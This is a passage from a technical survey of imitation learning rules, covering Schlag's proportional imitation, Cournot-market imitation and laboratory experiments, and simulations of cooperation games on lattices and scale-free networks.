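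Schlag shows that, among the rules that reach the limit, proportional imitation is the only one under which agents never copy a worse result, and the only one that always minimises both the number of switches and the variance of the population's average payoff. When two agents observe each other, the theorem fixes the difference between the probability that the poorer one copies the richer and the probability that the richer one copies the poorer. Both probabilities are therefore smallest when the richer agent never copies the poorer, as under proportional imitation.

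These are tie-breakers, since all the rules at the limit have the same expected gain. Proportional reviewing even needs less information. But the tie-breakers matter in a finite population. In the example with the certain 0.3, suppose ten agents start with five on each action, revise one at a time, and all have the same number of neighbours. The better action then eventually takes over with probability $1/(1 + (d/u)^5)$, where $u$ is the probability of switching to the better action and $d$ is the probability of switching away from it.

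| Rule | Switch to the better action | Switch to the worse action | Net flow to the better | Better action takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Proportional observation | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| Proportional reviewing | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Always copy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Copy anyone better | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.12 |

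The three rules at the limit have the same net flow, but the extra switching in both directions adds noise, which can wipe out the better action before it spreads.

Bjoernerstedt and Schlag, in *On the Evolution of Imitative Behavior*, let imitation rules compete with other rules when there are two actions. Rules with higher payoffs become more common, again according to the replicator equation. Suppose nearly everyone copies anyone who did better, and the population has drifted to the worse action. A few agents who always use the better action then earn more, and their rule spreads. If nearly everyone instead uses an improving rule with a positive $\sigma$, they settle on the better action before a rare rival rule can spread, so the rival has no advantage. Such improving rules are neutrally stable, which means a rival may do as well but not better.

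Schlag's standard covers only one round, so it doesn't show how long a finite population needs to settle on the best action. Lazarsfeld and Alistarh (2023), in *Simple Opinion Dynamics for No-Regret Learning*, study a closely related problem in computer science, in which all users of an action receive the same random reward in a given round. Their agents also have no memory, and the probability of copying depends only on the role model's reward. On the complete graph with $n$ agents, they prove that all agents very probably use the best action after a number of rounds at most proportional to $\sqrt{n}\log n$. The population's total shortfall relative to using the best action from the start stays below a bound that doesn't grow with the number of rounds.

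### Seeing more, or requiring more

In *Which one should I imitate?* (1996), Schlag shows that no single rule is best in every situation once an agent can observe two others. The natural candidate, copying the best neighbour, isn't even improving. In the example with the certain 0.3, a large population that uses this rule no longer ends up entirely on the worse action, but the better action's share settles at only about 71%. If the gamble wins with probability 0.32 instead of 0.4, it is still slightly better than the certain 0.3, but the worse action takes over completely.

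Schlag recommends an adjusted form of proportional imitation. With payoffs between 0 and 1, an agent who earned $x$ and saw two others earn $y$ and $z$ copies the one who earned $y$ with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2 - z)\max(y - x,\, 0),$$

and the one who earned $z$ with the same expression, $y$ and $z$ exchanged. An agent who earned 0.3 and saw payoffs of 1 and 0 would copy the winner with probability 0.7. If both others had earned 1, it would copy each with probability 0.35. So the agent never copies someone who did worse, but that person's low payoff makes it more willing to copy the other. In a large population, the better action spreads $2 - \bar\pi$ times as fast as with one observation, where $\bar\pi$ is the population's average payoff. In the example that is a factor of 1.6 to 1.7. The extra observation helps most when average payoffs are low.

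In the published version, *Which One Should I Imitate?* (1999), Schlag assumes an infinite population and looks for rules that lead it to the best action in the long run. Agents following an optimal rule must sometimes copy the second most successful agent in their sample, although less often than they copy the most successful one.

Morales (2003), in *Absolutely expedient imitative behavior*, also arrives at a proportional rule, but from a stricter requirement that an agent's expected payoff rise in every decision problem and for every combination of the others' actions. The agent in this model carries a probability for each action from round to round. To meet the requirement, it must change the probability of the action it just used in proportion to the difference between its own payoff and the one it observed. The observed payoff serves as an aspiration level, so the agent becomes more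 likely to repeat its action if it earned more than that and less likely if it earned less. Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004), in *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, study the same kind of requirement for decision makers with little prior information and little feedback.

### Payoffs that react to switching

In a game, an agent's payoff depends on what others do, so payoffs change as agents switch actions. Schlag extends the theorem to games between two separate populations, such as buyers and sellers. Agents copy members of their own population and play against members of the other. As long as the other population's actions stay fixed, randomly drawn opponents only add randomness to payoffs, and proportional imitation is again the best rule. If both populations revise at once, the result no longer applies.

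Ania (2000), in *Learning by Imitation when Playing the Field*, removes the separation by placing all agents in one population, where they play one game together, like firms in a single market. Ania proves that only trivial rules are then improving in every game, such as changing actions only after earning the minimum possible payoff, when there is nothing to lose. Under any other rule, there is some state in which an agent who earned more than the minimum may change its action, and one can construct a game in which that change lowers the agent's payoff to the minimum. The result holds even if every agent can observe everyone's actions and payoffs.

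Ania's standard covers every symmetric game, including games built to defeat a particular rule, so a rule that fails it may still do well in a narrower class. Ania gives an example in which firms with identical costs set prices and the firms with the lowest price share all the customers. If each firm copies the price of the most profitable firm, average profit never falls. When the lowest price is above cost, the firms charging it earn the most and the others copy them, which leaves the market price and total profit unchanged. When the lowest price is below cost, the firms charging it lose money, so they copy the higher-priced firms and the market price rises.

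In the prisoner's dilemma, the individual newcomer's standard and the planner's standard can conflict, although they coincide in Schlag's model. In a large population where everybody plays everybody, with $T = 1.4$ and $S = -0.2$, a cooperator who copies a defector raises its own payoff, so a newcomer would be satisfied with proportional imitation. The planner would not be, because the average payoff per game is 0.55 when half the population cooperates and falls to zero as defection spreads.

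On a network, proportional copying can fail to meet even the individual standard. In the earlier four-neighbour example, the defector lost by copying a richer cooperator. This cannot happen on average in Schlag's model, because an action has the same payoff distribution for every player.

### Unequal numbers of neighbours

Networks cause a second difficulty, even if the payoff to each action does not depend on what others choose. Schlag assumes that agent $a$ observes agent $b$ as often as $b$ observes $a$. This is true when agents sample the whole population at random, or when they sit on a circle and sample from a fixed number of nearest neighbours. But an agent with $k$ neighbours observes each of them with probability $1/k$, so two neighbours with different degrees observe each other with different probabilities.

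Three agents in a line are enough to show the effect. The middle agent uses the certain 0.3, and both end agents use the better gamble. The middle agent always observes an end agent and switches to the better action with probability 0.28. Each end agent always observes the middle agent and switches to the worse action with probability 0.18. The expected change in the number of agents who use the better action is $0.28 - 2 \times 0.18 = -0.08$, so proportional imitation is not improving on this network.

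The better action still has the advantage in the long run, but its chance of taking over depends heavily on which agents start with it. If one agent revises at a time, the better action takes over with probability 0.65 when the two end agents start with it, and 0.64 when only the middle agent does. If all three agents were neighbours of each other, it would take over with probability 0.80 from two initial users and 0.49 from one.

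Antal, Redner and Sood, in *Evolutionary dynamics on degree-heterogeneous graphs*, analyse this effect on large networks. In their voter model, a random agent picks a random neighbour and adopts its type, except that agents of the fitter type sometimes keep their own. With two actions and fixed payoff distributions, proportional imitation is the same process running more slowly, because only the ratio of the two switching probabilities matters. Antal and colleagues find that a single fitter agent's type takes over with probability proportional to that agent's degree. Others are likely to copy a well-connected agent before it copies any of them.

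Their analysis also suggests repairing Schlag's guarantee by weighting each agent by its degree. When neither type is fitter, the plain share of each type can drift systematically, but the degree-weighted share stays constant on average. The same weighting restores the symmetry for proportional imitation, because agent $a$ observes each neighbour with probability $1/k_a$, and multiplying by its weight $k_a$ gives 1 in both directions along every link. In the line of three, the weighted change is $2 \times 0.28 - 2 \times 0.18 = 0.20$. So if payoffs don't react to switching, the expected payoff of the population never falls on any network, provided that the average weights each agent by its degree.

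This does little to help a better action that starts with a random agent, since most agents on a scale-free network have few neighbours. Antal and colleagues find that if the action's advantage is small and the network is large, with no correlations between neighbours' degrees, unequal degrees multiply the action's chance of taking over by the square of the mean degree divided by the mean of the squared degrees. If 90% of agents have two neighbours and 10% have 22, that factor is $16/52$, or about 0.31.

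## 1997–2007: copying a competitor or copying a stranger

Ania's result shows that every copying rule lowers payoffs in at least one game, but it doesn't determine where players who copy end up in a particular game. Economists worked this out for the Cournot market, a standard model of competition in which several firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as their total output rises. The model has no network, since every firm competes with all the others and can observe them.

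*The evolution of walrasian behavior* (Vega Redondo, 1996; published in *Econometrica* in 1997) assumes that firms tend to copy the output of the most profitable firm and occasionally try something else. It proves that in the long run all firms choose the Walrasian output, which is what they would produce if each took the price as given. At that output, the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. Output is higher and profits are lower than in the Nash equilibrium.

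### Two firms

Suppose two firms produce at no cost and the price is $12 - Q$, where $Q$ is their total output. In the Nash equilibrium each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If one firm moves to 5, the price falls to 3. That firm's profit falls by 1 to 15, and its rival's falls by 4 to 12. Because the rival now earns 3 less than its competitor, under proportional imitation it copies with probability $3/\Phi$, while the firm that moved never copies back. Once both produce 5, each earns 10. If one then tries 6, it earns 6 against its rival's 5, and the rival copies again. Both firms now produce 6, the price is zero and neither earns anything.

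Cuts in output don't spread this way. A firm that cuts its output from 4 to 3 earns 15 while its rival earns 20, so it copies the rival and returns to 4, although each would earn 18 if both produced 3.

The two firms sell at the same price, so as long as that price is above cost, the firm that sells more earns more. For outputs $q_1$ and $q_2$, the difference in profits is

$$\pi_1 - \pi_2 = (12 - q_1 - q_2)(q_1 - q_2) = (q_2 - 6)^2 - (q_1 - 6)^2.$$

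The firm whose output is closer to 6 therefore always earns more. (When total output exceeds 12, $12 - Q$ is negative, so it must represent profit per unit after costs.) If the firms start at the same output and one experiments, its new output spreads only if it is closer to 6 than the old one.

If the firms only copied each other, they would stay at any output they all shared. A single experiment can move them from any other shared output to 6, but moving them away from 6 takes two at once. As experiments become rarer, the firms therefore spend nearly all their time at 6. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (2003), in *Imitation of Successful Behaviour in Cournot Markets*, trace the idea to Schaffer's papers of the late 1980s, and before that to Hamilton's 1970 argument that a species can improve its chances of survival by harming itself if it harms others more.

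### A firm in another market

The Nash outputs hold if each firm instead looks only at its counterpart in a second two-firm market with the same demand. All four firms start by producing 4 and earning 16. If one moves to 5, it earns 15, so its counterpart, which still earns 16, does not copy it. The firm that moved sees its counterpart earning more and sooner or later returns to 4. Its rival's profit has fallen to 12, but the rival's counterpart also produces 4, so the rival sees no different output to copy.

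The Walrasian outputs do not last when firms copy their counterparts. If all four firms produce 6 and one cuts back to 3, that firm earns 9 instead of nothing. Its rival earns 18, but its counterpart sees only the 9 and copies the cut. A change in output therefore spreads if it raises the profit of the firm that tries it, whatever it does to the rival's profit. In a Cournot market, a series of such changes can always lead to the Nash equilibrium.

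A firm can estimate what it would earn by copying a counterpart from that counterpart's profit, but this doesn't work with a competitor, because part of the gap between competitors' profits is damage that one has done to the other.

### Whom or how

Schlag's agents differ from Vega Redondo's firms in two respects. They observe counterparts who face the same problem elsewhere, rather than competitors, and they copy with a probability that depends on the payoff difference, whereas Vega Redondo's firms copy the best earner outright. Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2005) separate these two differences in the working paper *Imitation*. They consider a broad class of rules, including copying the best outright and several probabilistic rules, under which an agent never switches to an action that did worse than its own and has some chance of copying the best action it saw. Under all of these rules,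 agents who see only their competitors end at the Walrasian output, and agents who see only their counterparts end at the Nash output. They conclude that whom an agent imitates matters more than how it imitates.

In the published article, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2007) put this more cautiously, attributing the different predictions mainly to information and partly to the rules. The caution is justified because the rules also affect the predictions. Sequential proportional observation, one of Schlag's rules for agents who see two others, allows an agent to copy someone worse off. Under that rule, any shared output can be a long-run outcome, whomever the agents observe. When agents see both competitors and counterparts, the Walrasian output is among the long-run outcomes if they judge an action by the highest payoff it earned anywhere, but not if they judge it by its average payoff.

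Memory also changes the prediction. Alós-Ferrer (2001), in *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory*, shows that if firms remember at least one earlier round, every output from the Nash to the Walrasian level can be a long-run outcome. In the duopoly, a firm that sees its rival earn 15 from an output of 5 also remembers earning 16 from an output of 4, so it stays at 4. Firms at 6 also stay there, because if one cuts to 5, it earns 5 while its rival earns 6, the best result either remembers, so it goes back to 6.

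### Markets in the laboratory

*Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1997) reports an experiment in Berlin in which 120 subjects played in four-firm markets for 40 rounds. The Nash output was 19.8 per firm and the Walrasian output was 24.75. Five treatments varied what subjects knew about the market and about each other. Some subjects copied successful rivals when they had the information to do so, and others played best responses. Markets were less competitive when subjects knew more about demand and costs, and more competitive when they knew more about individual rivals. *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2000) also found that information about individual rivals made markets more competitive than information about averages only.

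One of the Berlin results doesn't fit imitation well. Subjects who saw their rivals' outputs and profits but knew nothing about the market produced so much that they lost money in almost every round. Copying the best earner would have led them to produce less, because when the price is below cost, the firm that produces least loses least.

Bosch-Domènech and Vriend found much less support for imitation among 126 students in Barcelona, who played in markets of two or three firms for 22 rounds. The treatments gave subjects essentially the same information but varied how hard it was to use. In the easy treatment, subjects had a table of profits and unlimited time. In the two harder ones, they had one minute, scattered information and a screen that highlighted the most profitable firm's output. If people imitate when a decision is too hard for them, output should have risen towards the Walrasian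 level of 30. In the last two rounds, average output in the duopolies was 18.2 in the easy treatment and 23.4 and 22.4 in the harder ones, against a Nash output of 20. With three firms, the averages were 23.7, 24.3 and 26.4, against a Nash output of 22. There was no trend towards 30. In a separate session that paid only the firm with the larger profit in each round, everyone chose 30 in the last two rounds, so subjects could find the Walrasian output when they had an incentive to.

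Firms in Barcelona did imitate, though. In the statistical model of whether firms raised or lowered their output, the best earner's output had more influence than the best response in every treatment. Imitation did not increase as the task became harder, but best responses became rarer.

Different caps on output may explain part of the disagreement. Subjects in Barcelona could produce at most 32, barely above the Walrasian output, while subjects in Berlin could produce about four times that output. In Bosch-Domènech and Vriend's simulations of imitators who sometimes experiment, a higher cap raised average output in every case. So some of the high output in Berlin may have come from random choices.

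Apesteguia and colleagues ran a cleaner test of the difference between copying a competitor and copying a stranger, with 162 subjects in Bonn. Each subject kept one of three roles for 60 rounds and played in groups of three that changed at random every round. The price was 120 minus total output and firms had no costs, but subjects knew only that their payoff depended on their own choice and the choices of two others. They chose among five actions, labelled a to e, which stood for outputs from 20 to 40. If all three firms produced the Nash output of 30, each earned 900, and if all three produced the Walrasian output of 40, each earned nothing. The treatments differed in whose actions and payoffs subjects saw after each round. The simulated players in the table had an 80% chance of copying the best earner they saw and otherwise chose at random.

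| Subjects saw | Predicted output | Average profit of simulated imitators, rounds 31–60 | Average profit of subjects, rounds 31–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same role in other groups | 30 | 855 | 805 |
| Both | 30, 36 or 40 | 591 | 691 |
| Their two competitors | 40 | 205 | 605 |

Profits did not differ significantly in the first round, but by the second half they differed significantly and in the predicted order. However, subjects who saw their competitors earned about three times as much as the simulated imitators. These subjects' average profit is what three firms would earn if each produced about 34, which is less than halfway from the Nash to the Walrasian output.

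Individual choices help explain why the effect was moderate. In about a third of cases, subjects switched to an action they had not just seen anyone use, which no imitator would do. About a tenth of subjects were almost pure imitators. Subjects copied competitors more readily than counterparts, even though a counterpart's payoff is the better guide.

The experiment was also the first laboratory test of Schlag's idea that copying increases with the payoff difference. Among subjects who changed their action, widening the gap between the best payoff they saw and their own by 100 points raised the chance of copying the best earner by about 5.5 percentage points if they saw competitors, 2.5 if they saw counterparts and 1.6 if they saw both. Copying therefore increased with the gap, as Schlag's rule predicts, but payoffs explained at most about 8% of the variation in these choices.

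Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues later showed that the Walrasian prediction fails in theory if firms' costs differ even slightly, but they found that it still describes laboratory behaviour well. When Friedman, Huck and colleagues let subjects play for much longer, output moved towards the collusive level, below Nash. Subjects learned that rivals quickly match an increase in output. In the duopoly, a firm that raises its output from 4 to 5 earns 10 instead of 16 once its rival has followed.

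### Imitation mixed with improvement

Schipper (2002) models a market in which some firms imitate and others play best responses, and the imitators can earn more. In the duopoly, an imitator that produces 6 earns 18, and a best responder that produces 3 earns 9. Neither firm has a reason under its own rule to change its output.

*Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025) shows that imitation need not take over when firms judge rules by their average past profits. Two imitators that each produce 6 earn nothing. If, after a long time, one of them starts playing best responses by mistake, it earns 9, while its rival's average still includes all the earlier zeros. The rival may then switch to best responses too, after which both move to the Nash output. If mistakes in choosing a rule are rarer than mistakes in choosing output, then in the long run either all firms imitate and produce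 the Walrasian output, or all play best responses and produce the Nash output.

Cartwright (2003), in *Imitation and the Emergence of Nash Equilibrium Play*, combines the two kinds of behaviour within each player. A player sometimes copies the best earner in a fixed reference group, and at other times switches to an action that would have raised its own payoff by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. If players stop changing their actions, none of them can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching alone, so their actions form an approximate Nash equilibrium.

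But play may never settle. In one of Cartwright's examples of pure imitation, a player who always earns nothing observes two others, one of whom always plays A and the other always B. Whichever action the first player uses, the observed player using the other action earns the most. The first player therefore never stops switching, and neither would a proportional imitator.

Cartwright proves that the mixture of imitation and improvement settles under three main conditions. The game must have so many players that no small group noticeably affects anyone else's payoff. Players must copy only within closed groups of similar players. Whenever a large enough set of players switches and all of them gain, the population's total payoff must rise. Under these conditions, a player who finds an improvement earns more than the rest of its group, who then copy it and gain as well. Each round of this raises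 the total payoff, and because there are finitely many states, the total cannot keep rising forever.

The first condition removes the mechanism behind Vega Redondo's result. The firm that moved from 4 to 5 came out ahead only because it hurt its rival more than itself, and in a large enough game no player can do that. A competitor is then as good a role model as a stranger, provided it is similar. The third condition excludes many games, including the prisoner's dilemma, where a group that defects together gains less than the others lose. (Players there would end up defecting anyway, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.)

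In *Learning to play approximate Nash equilibria in games with many players*, Cartwright (2003) also constructs a game in which imitation alone can fail to settle, as can improvement alone, but a mixture of the two always settles. Imitation can also lead to a better equilibrium. Suppose everyone uses an old technology and earns 1. A new one gives each player 2 if everyone adopts it, but almost nothing to an ordinary player who adopts it alone. One unusual player earns 2 from it even alone, and switches. Nobody else can gain by switching individually, so improvement stops there. But if all the others copy the best earner at once, everyone earns 2. This requires them to copy somebody unlike themselves, which Cartwright's theorem doesn't allow, and the first few to switch would lose nearly all their earnings if the rest did not follow.

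## 1992–2009: simulations of the prisoner's dilemma and snowdrift games on lattices and scale-free networks

In 1992 the biologists Martin Nowak and Robert May studied agents who play a prisoner's dilemma only with their neighbours on a square grid, or lattice. All agents revised their strategies at the same time by copying their most successful neighbour. Cooperators and defectors could coexist indefinitely, whereas defectors take over if everybody plays everybody. Nowak and May's explanation was that cooperators survive in clusters, because a cooperator whose neighbours mostly cooperate earns enough to persist next to a few defectors.

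The result depended on the copying rule. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, simulated 10,000 agents under five rules, with payoffs covering the prisoner's dilemma, snowdrift, stag hunt and harmony games. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lattice substantially raised cooperation only when agents copied their best neighbour. It made almost no difference under proportional imitation.

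### What happens at the edge of a cluster

Suppose each agent has eight neighbours, and a straight boundary separates large blocks of cooperators and defectors. A cooperator at the boundary has five cooperating and three defecting neighbours, so it earns $5 + 3S$. A defector at the boundary has three cooperating neighbours and earns $3T$. The cooperator earns more if $T - S < 5/3$. Roca and colleagues find that when agents copy their best neighbour, $T - S = 5/3$ is the most important line between games that end in full cooperation and games that end in full defection.

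Take $S = 0$ and $T = 1.5$, so that boundary cooperators earn 5 and boundary defectors 4.5. If agents copy the best neighbour, the whole front row of defectors switches at once, and the boundary moves forward and stays straight. Under proportional imitation, $\Phi$ is 12, and a boundary defector switches with probability $\tfrac{3}{8} \times 0.5/12 \approx 0.016$. The few that switch are isolated. Each has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3, while the defectors on either side of it now have four and earn 6. It switches back with probability $\tfrac{2}{8} \times 3/12 \approx 0.063$, four times the probability that it switched to cooperation.

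With $T = 1.8$, the boundary defectors earn 5.4, more than the boundary cooperators. Defection still can't advance when players copy their best neighbour, because each boundary cooperator also sees a cooperator in the row behind it who earns 8. A proportional imitator looks at only one neighbour, so it sometimes sees a boundary defector and copies it. That new defector has five cooperating neighbours and earns 9, so its neighbours are likely to copy it if they look at it.

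Hauert (2004), in *Cooperation in structured populations*, an interactive tutorial on the website EvoLudo, shows the same process in motion. A broad stripe of cooperators begins to expand, but unevenly. Its edge becomes ragged, defectors break in, and small clusters of cooperators come loose. Some grow and split in two, and others shrink and vanish. In these simulations each agent compares itself with all its neighbours instead of one, and any who earned more may take its place with a probability proportional to the difference. (Roca and colleagues tested this variant too and found only small changes from proportional imitation.)

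The tutorial nevertheless presents the prisoner's dilemma as a case where space promotes cooperation, and calls the result very robust. Hauert sets $T = 1 + r$ and $S = -r$, where $r$ is the ratio of the cost of cooperating to its benefit, and cooperators survive only if $r$ is small. The two accounts are compatible because such games fill one corner of the range that Roca and colleagues averaged over, which ran up to $T = 2$ and down to $S = -1$. Their criticism of an earlier study by Hauert is stronger. That study concluded that the benefit of space hardly depends on the update rule, but it ran for 48 rounds on a lattice of $51 \times 51$ agents, and Roca and colleagues find that populations of that size need well over 1,000 rounds to reach a steady level.

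### Thin clusters in the snowdrift game

Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in *Nature* in 2004 that a lattice often reduces cooperation in the snowdrift game, even though in a mixed population this game favours cooperators more than the prisoner's dilemma does. They set $T = 1 + r$ and $S = 1 - r$, for which the cooperating share of a mixed population settles at $1 - r$. On a lattice where each player had eight neighbours, the share was higher than that only when $r$ was small. At medium and high values of $r$ it was lower, and cooperators died out well before $r$ reached 1.

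In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survive in compact clusters, where they mostly meet each other. In the snowdrift game they form thin filaments, because a player's best reply to a neighbour is to do the opposite of what that neighbour does.

The payoffs at $r = 0.7$ show how a filament of cooperators grows. A single cooperator among defectors earns $8 \times 0.3 = 2.4$, and each defector next to it earns 1.7, so a neighbour may well copy it. Two cooperators side by side then earn $1 + 7 \times 0.3 = 3.1$ each. Of the ten defectors touching the pair, the six at its ends each touch only one cooperator, earn 1.7, and may switch to cooperation. The four along its sides touch both cooperators and earn 3.4, so the cooperators may copy them and switch to defection. The cluster therefore tends to lengthen at its tips and erode along its sides. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator earns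 less than the defectors around it, so cooperators can survive only in clusters.

Other studies on the same kind of lattice reached different results. Killingback and Doebeli reported in 1996 that spatial structure raises cooperation in this game. Sysi-Aho and colleagues found in 2005 that it raises cooperation for some values of $r$ and lowers it for others, roughly the reverse of Hauert and Doebeli's pattern. Roca and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the update rules, because agents copied their best neighbour in the 1996 study and played best responses in the 2005 one. They also compared a lattice where each agent has eight neighbours with a mixed population, and found the following.

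| Rule | Stag hunt | Snowdrift | Prisoner's dilemma | Does one-at-a-time updating matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | much more cooperation | somewhat less | almost no change | no |
| The same, comparing with all neighbours | much more | somewhat less | almost no change | no |
| Moran rule | somewhat more | little change | little change | a little |
| Copy the best neighbour | almost full cooperation | more | more | in some snowdrift games |

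Under the Moran rule, an agent chooses among its own action and its neighbours' actions with probability proportional to payoff, so it may copy a neighbour who did worse. The fifth rule, the Fermi rule, gave much the same results as proportional imitation when $\beta = 10$, but the effect of the lattice weakened as $\beta$ fell.

Roca and colleagues explain why a lattice helps cooperators in the stag hunt and hurts them in the snowdrift game. Imitators cluster, so agents tend to have more cooperating neighbours than the population average would suggest. In the stag hunt with $S = -0.65$ and $T = 0.65$, cooperating earns more than defecting only if more than 65% of one's opponents cooperate, so a well-mixed population that starts at 50% ends in universal defection. On the lattice, some neighbourhoods exceed 65% by chance, and in the simulation cooperation spread from them to the whole population.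 In the snowdrift game, switches between the two strategies balance when the cooperating share *around* the agents reaches $S/(S+T-1)$. Since that local share is higher than the overall share, the overall share must be below the balance point. The argument is rough, because it assigns the same local share to cooperators and defectors, but it gets the direction of both effects right. It also explains why the lattice has little effect in the prisoner's dilemma, which has no balance point to shift.

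For clusters to spread in this way, an agent's neighbours have to be neighbours of each other. On a lattice with four neighbours per agent they never are, and the results resemble those on a random network in which everybody has four neighbours. With eight neighbours per agent, three in seven pairs of an agent's neighbours are linked. An agent that copies a well-placed cooperator is then next to several of that cooperator's partners, so it starts out with good payoffs. Rewiring 1% of the links at random creates shortcuts across the lattice but keeps most of the triangles formed by linked neighbours, and it left the final share of cooperators practically unchanged.

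### Does it matter who revises when?

A year after Nowak and May's paper, Huberman and Glance pointed out that its agents all revise their strategies at the same time. When agents instead revised one at a time, cooperation disappeared in one of Nowak and May's games. If that result had been typical, cooperators would have survived on lattices only because the simulations made all agents revise simultaneously.

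Huberman and Glance's example is not typical. Roca and colleagues ran all their simulations with both synchronous and asynchronous updating. Under proportional imitation, the outcomes were very similar, and so was the path towards them when time was measured in revisions per agent. Under copying the best neighbour, the important differences were in snowdrift games with $S$ below about 0.3 and $T$ above 5/3, the region that contains Huberman and Glance's example. This is probably because proportional imitators already switch at different times, since each copies only with some probability. Copying the best neighbour is deterministic, so any randomness has to come from the timing of updates.

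### Hubs

On a lattice every agent has the same number of neighbours, whereas in a scale-free network most agents have few and a handful, called hubs, have very many. The usual way to build a scale-free network is the Barabási–Albert model, in which agents join one at a time and each links to a fixed number of existing agents, chosen with probability proportional to the number of links they already have.

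Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco simulated 10,000 proportional imitators on such networks in 2005. In the prisoner's dilemma they set $R = 1$ and $S = P = 0$, so $T$ was the only free payoff. Cooperation dominated in both this game and the snowdrift game over the whole range they studied. In *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (2006), Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts varied $T$ from 0 to 2 and $S$ from −1 to 1. Each network had 10,000 agents with four neighbours on average, and half of the agents cooperated at the start. After 10,000 rounds, they averaged the share of cooperators over the next 1,000. They used the standard $\Phi$, which grows with the larger of the two agents' degrees.

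On Barabási–Albert networks, cooperators eliminated defectors in every snowdrift game, however large the temptation. In the prisoner's dilemma they survived over a broad range of payoffs, but a negative $S$ remained a serious threat to them, much more than a large $T$. When Santos and colleagues shuffled the links at random but kept every agent's degree the same, cooperation fell but stayed well above the level in a mixed population. In the original networks, the oldest agents have the most links and tend to be linked to each other, so cooperating hubs can support one another. Shuffling breaks up these links. Networks with only mild differences in degree increased cooperation less.

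A cooperating hub can spread cooperation to its neighbours. For example, let $R = 1$, $S = P = 0$ and $T = 1.5$. A cooperating hub has 20 neighbours, 10 of whom cooperate, so it earns 10. One of the defectors has no neighbour except the hub. It earns 1.5, and since $\Phi = 20 \times 1.5 = 30$, it copies the hub with probability $(10 - 1.5)/30 \approx 0.28$. If it does, the hub's payoff rises to 11, and other defectors like this one become more likely to copy the hub.

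If the hub defects, it earns $10 \times 1.5 = 15$, and a cooperator whose only neighbour is the hub earns nothing and copies it with probability one half. Each neighbour that switches to defection reduces the hub's payoff by 1.5, until no cooperating neighbours are left and the hub earns zero. Any neighbour that cooperates successfully elsewhere can then convert the hub to cooperation. A cooperating hub's payoff, by contrast, rises as its neighbours copy it.

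The cooperating hub is not playing a best response, since it would earn 15 instead of 10 by defecting. But it can switch only by imitating a defecting neighbour who earned more than 10. At $T = 1.5$, such a defector needs at least seven cooperating neighbours, and few agents have that many in a network with four neighbours on average. If $S$ is negative, a defector can out-earn the hub more easily. With $S = -0.5$, for example, the hub's ten defecting neighbours reduce its payoff from 10 to 5.

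### Who keeps cooperating

Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues, in *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, examined whether the same agents cooperate all the time. They used the same rule and the same prisoner's dilemma with $S = P = 0$, on networks of 4,000 agents with four neighbours on average. Once the share of cooperators had levelled off, they tracked each agent for 10,000 rounds. Some cooperated in every round and some defected in every round. The rest kept switching, even though the average level of cooperation was stable, and they were the largest group over a wide range of $T$.

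Permanent cooperators and permanent defectors can share a link only if their payoffs stay equal, so switchers nearly always lie between them. A group of permanent cooperators is safe as long as no defector next to a member with $k_c$ cooperating neighbours has more than $k_c/T$ cooperating neighbours itself. In the hub example this limit is 6.7, so a defector needs at least seven cooperating neighbours to exceed it.

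The scale-free networks always had a single connected core of permanent cooperators that included the hubs. As the temptation $T$ rose, the core lost its outer members but stayed connected, and it still existed at some values of $T$ above 2. In random networks where degrees differ little, the permanent cooperators formed several separate groups. More of them were neighbors of switchers, and their number fell abruptly as $T$ increased. For some values of $T$, nearly everybody in these networks was a switcher.

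### Summed or averaged payoffs

The hub in the example earns 10 mainly because it plays 20 games. Its average per game is only 0.5, against the defector's 1.5. If agents compare averages, the defector never copies the hub, and the hub may copy the defector. Even if all 20 of its neighbours cooperated, the hub would average only 1 and could still copy a single defector with one link.

In *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation in Complex Networks*, Tomassini, Luthi and Pestelacci reproduced Santos and Pacheco's results with summed payoffs. When they repeated the simulations with average payoffs, cooperation dropped to about the level found on lattices and random networks. They also divided each agent's total payoff by $k^d$, where $d = 0$ gives the sum and $d = 1$ the average. Cooperation declined steadily as $d$ rose, for every temptation value they tried.

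Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, kept the sums but charged every agent a cost $h$ for each game it plays. This leaves the prisoner's dilemma itself unchanged, since the cost is the same for both actions, but a hub pays it many times over. The table applies both changes to the hub and its defecting neighbour. (For averages $\Phi$ is 1.5, the widest possible gap.)

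| How agents count payoffs | Hub | Defector | Who may copy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 1.5 | defector | 0.28 |
| Sum, with a cost of 0.3 per game | 4 | 1.2 | defector | 0.09 |
| Sum, with a cost of 0.5 per game | 0 | 1.0 | hub | 0.03 |
| Average per game | 0.5 | 1.5 | hub | 0.67 |

Masuda simulated 5,000 agents with eight neighbours on average, comparing scale-free networks with random networks in which every agent had exactly eight. The cost $h$ had no effect on the equal-degree networks. On the scale-free ones, agents with many links earned the most as long as $h$ stayed below about 0.24. Above that, they earned the least and began to copy their poorly connected neighbours. Scale-free networks had more cooperators than equal-degree networks for $T$ up to 1.4 at $h = 0.3$ and up to 1.1 at $h = 0.6$, but they had no advantage at $h = 1$.

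When $h$ exceeds about 2, roughly half of the agents cooperate after 5,000 rounds, whatever the temptation. This apparent recovery in cooperation is left over from the start, when half of the agents cooperated. Agents with few links kept their first action, in some runs for more than 300,000 rounds. Masuda expects the share of cooperators to fall eventually.

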